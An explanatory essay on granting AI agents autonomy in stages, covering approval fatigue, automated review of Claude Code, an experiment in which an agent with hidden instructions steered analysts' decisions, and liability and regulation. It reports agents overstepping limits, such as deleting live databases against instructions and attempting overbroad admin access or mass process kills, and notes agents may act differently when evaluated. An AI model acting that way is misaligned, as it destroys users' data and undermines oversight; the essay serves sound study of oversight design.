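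Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Half of active command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approving actions defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

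*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links these habits to actual problems, finding that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A user who has approved 50 deletions may just be tired of being asked.

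### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as severe if it was at least comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

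These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind. The safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, and 63 of those contain severe harm. They flag 3,000 of the automatically reviewed sessions, perhaps because they are quicker to flag sessions in which the reviewer has blocked something, and 72 of those contain severe harm. The shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, as Anthropic found, yet severe harm is more common with automated review. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the total number of sessions of each kind and how many it flagged.

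Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so users who followed this advice would have done more of their dangerous work in manual mode. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a user's allow rule, without a prompt. Those actions would be the fault of a permissive rule and wouldn't show how well people read prompts.

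Session length could bias the comparison in the other direction. Agents work longer between interruptions in auto mode, so an automatically reviewed session may contain more actions that could go wrong. A lower rate of harm per session would then understate the reviewer's advantage per action. Anthropic could settle most of these questions by randomly assigning new users a starting mode and counting severe harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

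### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to replace approval with active monitoring. They use full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

The figures fit that reading, but they also fit others. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the shift may come from the product's settings at the time, which started every new user on manual approval. The increase is also small in absolute terms. Experienced users still leave about 91 turns in 100 alone, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says they don't intervene much more often.

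Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Supervision therefore depends partly on the agent recognising when it needs help, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

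Interrupting an agent works only if the user notices the problem while the damage can still be avoided. It suits programming, where people can test the result and go back to an earlier version. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. An approval prompt at least gives the user a chance to refuse a deletion like that before it happens.

### When experts adopt the agent's view

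A person can read an agent's proposal closely and still leave the decision to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) describes an experiment on this, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Fifty analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices, each between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

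A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case changed their minds in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6 per cent when it agreed.

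When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A company that interviewed its approvers would therefore learn little about how much they had deferred to the agent.

The experiment probably overstates how strongly agents influence experts in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding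 the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* raises a more basic objection: both options were reasonable every time, and someone who follows a good argument for a reasonable option hasn't necessarily stopped thinking. The experiment therefore can't show that experts would accept a dangerous proposal. It is more relevant to decisions like the mail-order company's cut-off date, where several answers look sensible and an employee reviews the agent's choice. The employee's approval may add little independent judgement, even if they read the whole plan.

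TecnoAndroid also describes a July 2026 study in which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions and let them decline to answer any of them. When shown the wrong advice, people said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, and their confidence almost doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants were not supervising an agent, but an approver who sees a confident, mistaken proposal is in a similar position.

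## Is granting autonomy in stages justified?

Deployers who limit their agents mostly give practical reasons. According to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), companies worry less about an agent with plans of its own than about an unpredictable system making a wrong decision while it has access to critical operations.

### Why operators hold agents back

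Some executives doubt that agents are reliable enough. Vineet Moroney of the software firm Xoriant argues that errors stay contained in processes where the same input always produces the same output, but become more common with language models, whose responses to the same input can vary. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT firm Cognizant, warns that agents may do risky things when they interact with each other. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

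Others are more concerned about the size of a possible loss. Sharda Tickoo, who runs the Indian business of the security company TrendAI, thinks the main challenge is to contain the damage from one wrong decision, for example by limiting what each agent can access. She regards a "kill switch" as the last line of defence. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a switch would have been too slow to stop it.

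Payments companies also consider who will have to answer for the result. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* draws on interviews with executives at Paymentology, Tungsten Automation, Maverick Payments and i2c. The executives want evidence that a system can handle a type of decision before they widen its permissions, and they send unusually large or unfamiliar payments to employees. After an institution stops approving decisions individually, it still has to explain and support each one. This affects customers' trust as well as liability, because a customer whose payment fails will want a reason beyond the fact that an agent made the decision.

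Zheng and colleagues, at ExxonMobil, turn this into the rule that an agent should have no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. They expect most real applications to stay within the lowest three of their five permission levels.

A survey of 500 large companies by Infosys and HfS Research suggests that such caution is common. Almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16 per cent thought their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents, and 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells IT services to companies like these, and the survey measured how ready they felt, not how often their agents failed. Some of the limits may not reflect caution, since the report also lists poor access to data as an obstacle.

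### What a stage is worth

The general case for granting autonomy in stages is that a deployer can learn about an agent while its mistakes are still small, and can withdraw a permission that causes problems. Companies already treat new employees this way. Zheng and colleagues point out that an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval for it.

Anthropic reports two internal incidents that show the kind of mistake an automated reviewer can catch. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. In the other, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The reviewer blocked Claude in both cases. Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't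 report how many similar actions got through.

Whether a stage is worth its cost depends on a few quantities. Suppose a company gives up a benefit of *b* a day by holding its agent at a lower stage for *t* days. The agent has a serious fault with probability *q*, and the stage reveals the fault with probability *d*. The fault costs *S* if it appears during the stage and *L* if it appears after the company has granted full autonomy. The stage is worth it on average if

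*bt* < *qd*(*L* − *S*)

Suppose the mail-order company would save £200 a day by letting its records agent delete records on its own, so a 30-day trial costs £6,000 in lost savings. There is a 5 per cent chance that the agent has a serious fault. The fault would cost £10,000 during the trial, when the agent handles small batches, and £300,000 afterwards.

| Situation | Average loss the trial prevents | Worth £6,000? |
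|---|---|---|
| The trial reveals the fault 80% of the time | £11,600 | Yes |
| The same, but a backup limits the later loss to £20,000 | £400 | No |
| No backup, and the trial reveals the fault only 10% of the time | £1,450 | No |

These invented numbers illustrate that stages are worthwhile for faults that are expensive and likely to show up early. If the company can cheaply undo the damage, it may as well let the agent start without a trial. If the fault is too rare to appear in a trial, the company needs a different safeguard, such as the backup.

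The claim that each step can be reversed is also only partly true. A company can revoke a permission in seconds, but that doesn't undo what the agent did with it. The company may also have nobody to hand the work back to if the employees who used to do it have left or lost the skill, as Bainbridge warned about factory operators.

### The cost of waiting

An agent that could safely work alone is less useful while it waits for approval. Anthropic argues that this is already happening on a large scale and calls it a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

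Part of its evidence is the length of Claude Code's longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic reasons that if ability had been the only limit, each new model should have produced a jump, so existing models could probably have worked for longer than they did.

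Anthropic also compares these turns with a measurement by METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, and METR's tests had no real consequences. Few deployers would let an agent work unsupervised on tasks it fails half the time, so the estimate is of little use in deciding how much autonomy to grant.

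The smooth rise has other possible explanations, several of which Anthropic itself lists. Users may have brought more ambitious tasks, and the product may have improved between model releases. Anthropic's data suggest that some users could let Claude run for longer, but they don't show which users or for which tasks.

Anthropic claims a more direct benefit for automated review, saying that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review and merge. Anthropic doesn't describe its method or a comparison group. Developers who adopt a new feature early may already have been more productive, or may have switched it on at the start of a busy project. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure whether the changes were useful, and a developer can raise it by splitting one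 change into two.

Even if the 25 per cent figure is right, it supports removing only some checks. One team at Adobe uses auto mode to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Instead of checking each command, its engineers review the finished changes while they can still easily reject them. A company that finds a lower stage too slow may be able to do the same, as long as the agent can't do lasting damage before the review.

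### Approving everything

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that a stage in which a person approves every action may add work without making the agent much safer. In February 2026, months before it published that experiment, Anthropic advised policymakers not to require such approval because it had found that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent. It argued that requiring approval for everything would slow people down "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in when it matters.

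Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is sound within its scope. If people approve an agent's actions without reading them, the resulting record is worse than none because it can be mistaken for evidence that the agent is reliable.

The best reply is to ask for approval less often. An employee who sees three prompts a day, all for permanent deletions, has more reason to read them than one who sees 300. Anthropic accepts a version of this, since it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Monitoring can't fully replace approval, especially outside programming. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

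### Why stages tend to rise

Critics of staging can also point out that deployers raise autonomy more readily than they lower it. Convenience is one cause. Anthropic reported that in mid-2026, the share of active command-line users of Claude Code with rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Each rule saves the user a little time, and nothing reminds them to delete it later. Competition is another cause, because a product that interrupts people more than its rivals do will probably lose users. Within a few months in 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default and Amazon added a similar feature to Kiro.

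Companies and regulators do sometimes reduce autonomy. OpenAI withdrew tool use from its most capable models, California took away Cruise's driverless permits, Aurora put observers back in its trucks, and Amazon began to require a colleague's review for access to live systems. But three of these reductions came after something had gone wrong, and Aurora made its change because the truck maker asked for it, whereas the increases in autonomy happened without any such trigger.

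*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, gives an invented example of where this can lead. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the payments.

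A deployer can counter this drift by making permissions expire. The guidance recommends access that lasts only as long as the task, and rules that automatically restrict an agent after unexpected behaviour. The mail-order company could apply the same idea to a whole stage, so that the agent's right to delete on its own lapses after 90 days unless a manager renews it. The manager might renew it without much thought, but at least the default would be less autonomy.

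### Rare disasters

A good record on small tasks is weak evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster. By the 3/*n* bound, 3,000 clean actions are still compatible with one failure per 1,000. The small tasks may also differ from the large ones, and the joint guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them. A deployer who treats each stage as proof that the next one is safe could therefore become more confident, and less careful, than one who had never run a trial.

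This is a strong objection to using stages alone. It has less force if the deployer keeps a gate on irreversible actions at every stage, however good the agent's record is. Zheng and colleagues classify actions by type. They count an agent's changes to stored program code as reversible, because people can restore an earlier version, but not the commands it sends to a chemical process. At their supervised level, an action needs human approval, a way to reverse it or some other means of limiting the harm. A long record of good code changes would not justify letting the same agent control a reactor.

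### Should anyone grant full autonomy?

According to Anthropic's summary, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, also objects to systems that carry out plans written by a language model. Business Standard reports that he calls them a "really bad idea" because the model's output is unpredictable, not because they are malicious.

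If they are right, deployers should never remove the person entirely, and staging carries a particular danger because it lets them do so through steps that each look small and responsible.

In Anthropic's data, more autonomous actions were not always rated riskier. The company had Claude rate groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The ratings are rough and useful mainly for comparing actions with each other, and some of the actions may have been simulations. The ratings suggest that risk depends at least as much on the task as on the level of autonomy.

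That doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, though. People probably grant autonomy mostly where little can go wrong, which would produce this pattern even if autonomy always added risk. An agent that moved the chemicals unsupervised would presumably be more dangerous than one a chemist was watching.

So a ban on the highest level of autonomy would suit some tasks much better than others. There is little reason to forbid an agent from sending meeting reminders unattended. A permanent limit is easier to defend for a system that can write and run its own code on live infrastructure, and the deployer can still grant autonomy in stages below that limit. The deployer can set the limit at the start, before convenience and a good record make it tempting to grant more autonomy.

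### Who is responsible when an agent "goes rogue"

The arguments so far concern the risk of an accident, but there is also a dispute about who should answer for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), promised at an event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He objected to the idea that agents "break loose", and claimed that when AI companies had described agents this way, audit trails later showed that the agents had followed instructions. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his comparison: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

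Ferguson is right that calling an agent "rogue" can obscure a human decision. Someone left a powerful token where the PocketOS agent could find it, and someone let Replit's agent keep its access to the live database during a code freeze. But his account of the audit trails doesn't fit either case well. Jer Crane says nobody asked the agent to delete anything, and Lemkin told his agent not to make changes.

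In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) argues that an agent can break its instructions, as he says the PocketOS agent did, but can't use more access than people have given it, deliberately or by mistake. He divides the human decisions among the developer, who designs the product and decides whether it asks for confirmation; the deployer, who connects it to data and other systems; and the user, who makes the request. For example, a user might ask only for a draft reply, but the agent could still send a customer's private details to a stranger if the deployer had connected it to outgoing email and the developer had set it to send without asking.

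The hammer comparison doesn't help choose among these three. In the OpenAI incidents, one company built the agent, deployed it and gave it its task, so it hardly matters which role is blamed. But in the PocketOS incident, Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the product, Railway designed the token and Crane's company put the agent to work. Ferguson's record suggests he wouldn't automatically blame the developer. In 2024, as Brinsa recounts, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews. He argued that a company that makes a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law.

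Ferguson's remarks aren't law, as Brinsa points out. But Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. He expects companies to need permanent logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. Hacking laws may be harder to apply. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that they are badly suited to agents. The main federal statute, for example, applies only to a person who accesses a computer "intentionally", and perhaps nobody at the company intended the agent to break in.

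Blame can also fall too heavily on a person. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

An approval prompt can easily create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the mail-order company's agent asks an employee to approve its 80th command of the day, and the command wipes the invoices. The log shows the employee clicked "yes". But if 86 per cent of people would approve an obviously dangerous command, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should have expected this. Logs like those Zweifel-Keegan describes could make the problem worse, because they record who authorised an action but not necessarily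 how little information the prompt gave them. To judge the employee fairly, investigators would also need to know what the employee saw, how many prompts they had answered that day, and whether they could have refused without falling behind on their work.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The oversight must match the system's risk, level of autonomy and setting.

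The duty doesn't apply yet because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Article 14 doesn't require developers to grant autonomy in stages or a person to approve each action. An agent that tidies up a shop's customer records would probably not count as high-risk.

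The United States has no comparable federal rule for agents. Ferguson wants to use existing consumer protection and product liability laws before anyone writes new ones. Voluntary promises may still have some legal effect, because the FTC can act against companies that break public commitments. Zweifel-Keegan applies this reasoning to the safety commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House in September 2026.

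Binding requirements to grant autonomy in stages exist mainly for particular uses. California imposes them through its permits for driverless vehicles, and Utah imposes them through its agreements with the companies in its prescription pilots.

### What governments advise

The most direct official support for staging is the guidance that includes the purchasing-agent example. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies. They recommend giving AI agents more access and independence in phases, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand or withdraw their autonomy. The guidance is not legally binding.

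The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive, and never to give them unrestricted access. A company that followed all of this advice could let its agent tag customer enquiries alone after a good trial, but it could not let the agent manage the payroll alone, however well it had performed. The agencies expect to remain this cautious until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

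High-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, would always need a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. In contrast, the level 4 agent that Feng and colleagues describe has to recognise consequential actions itself. Anthropic also trains Claude to stop and ask when it is uncertain, as a supplement to outside controls.

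Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, written for companies that deploy agents, on 22 January 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It advises them to choose suitable tasks and to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start (FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*). An update on 20 May added case studies and more advice on automation bias and on agents supplied by other companies (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

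Like the six agencies, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wants human approval at important points, including irreversible actions. It also asks companies to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. Companies could do this with planted prompts like Anthropic's.
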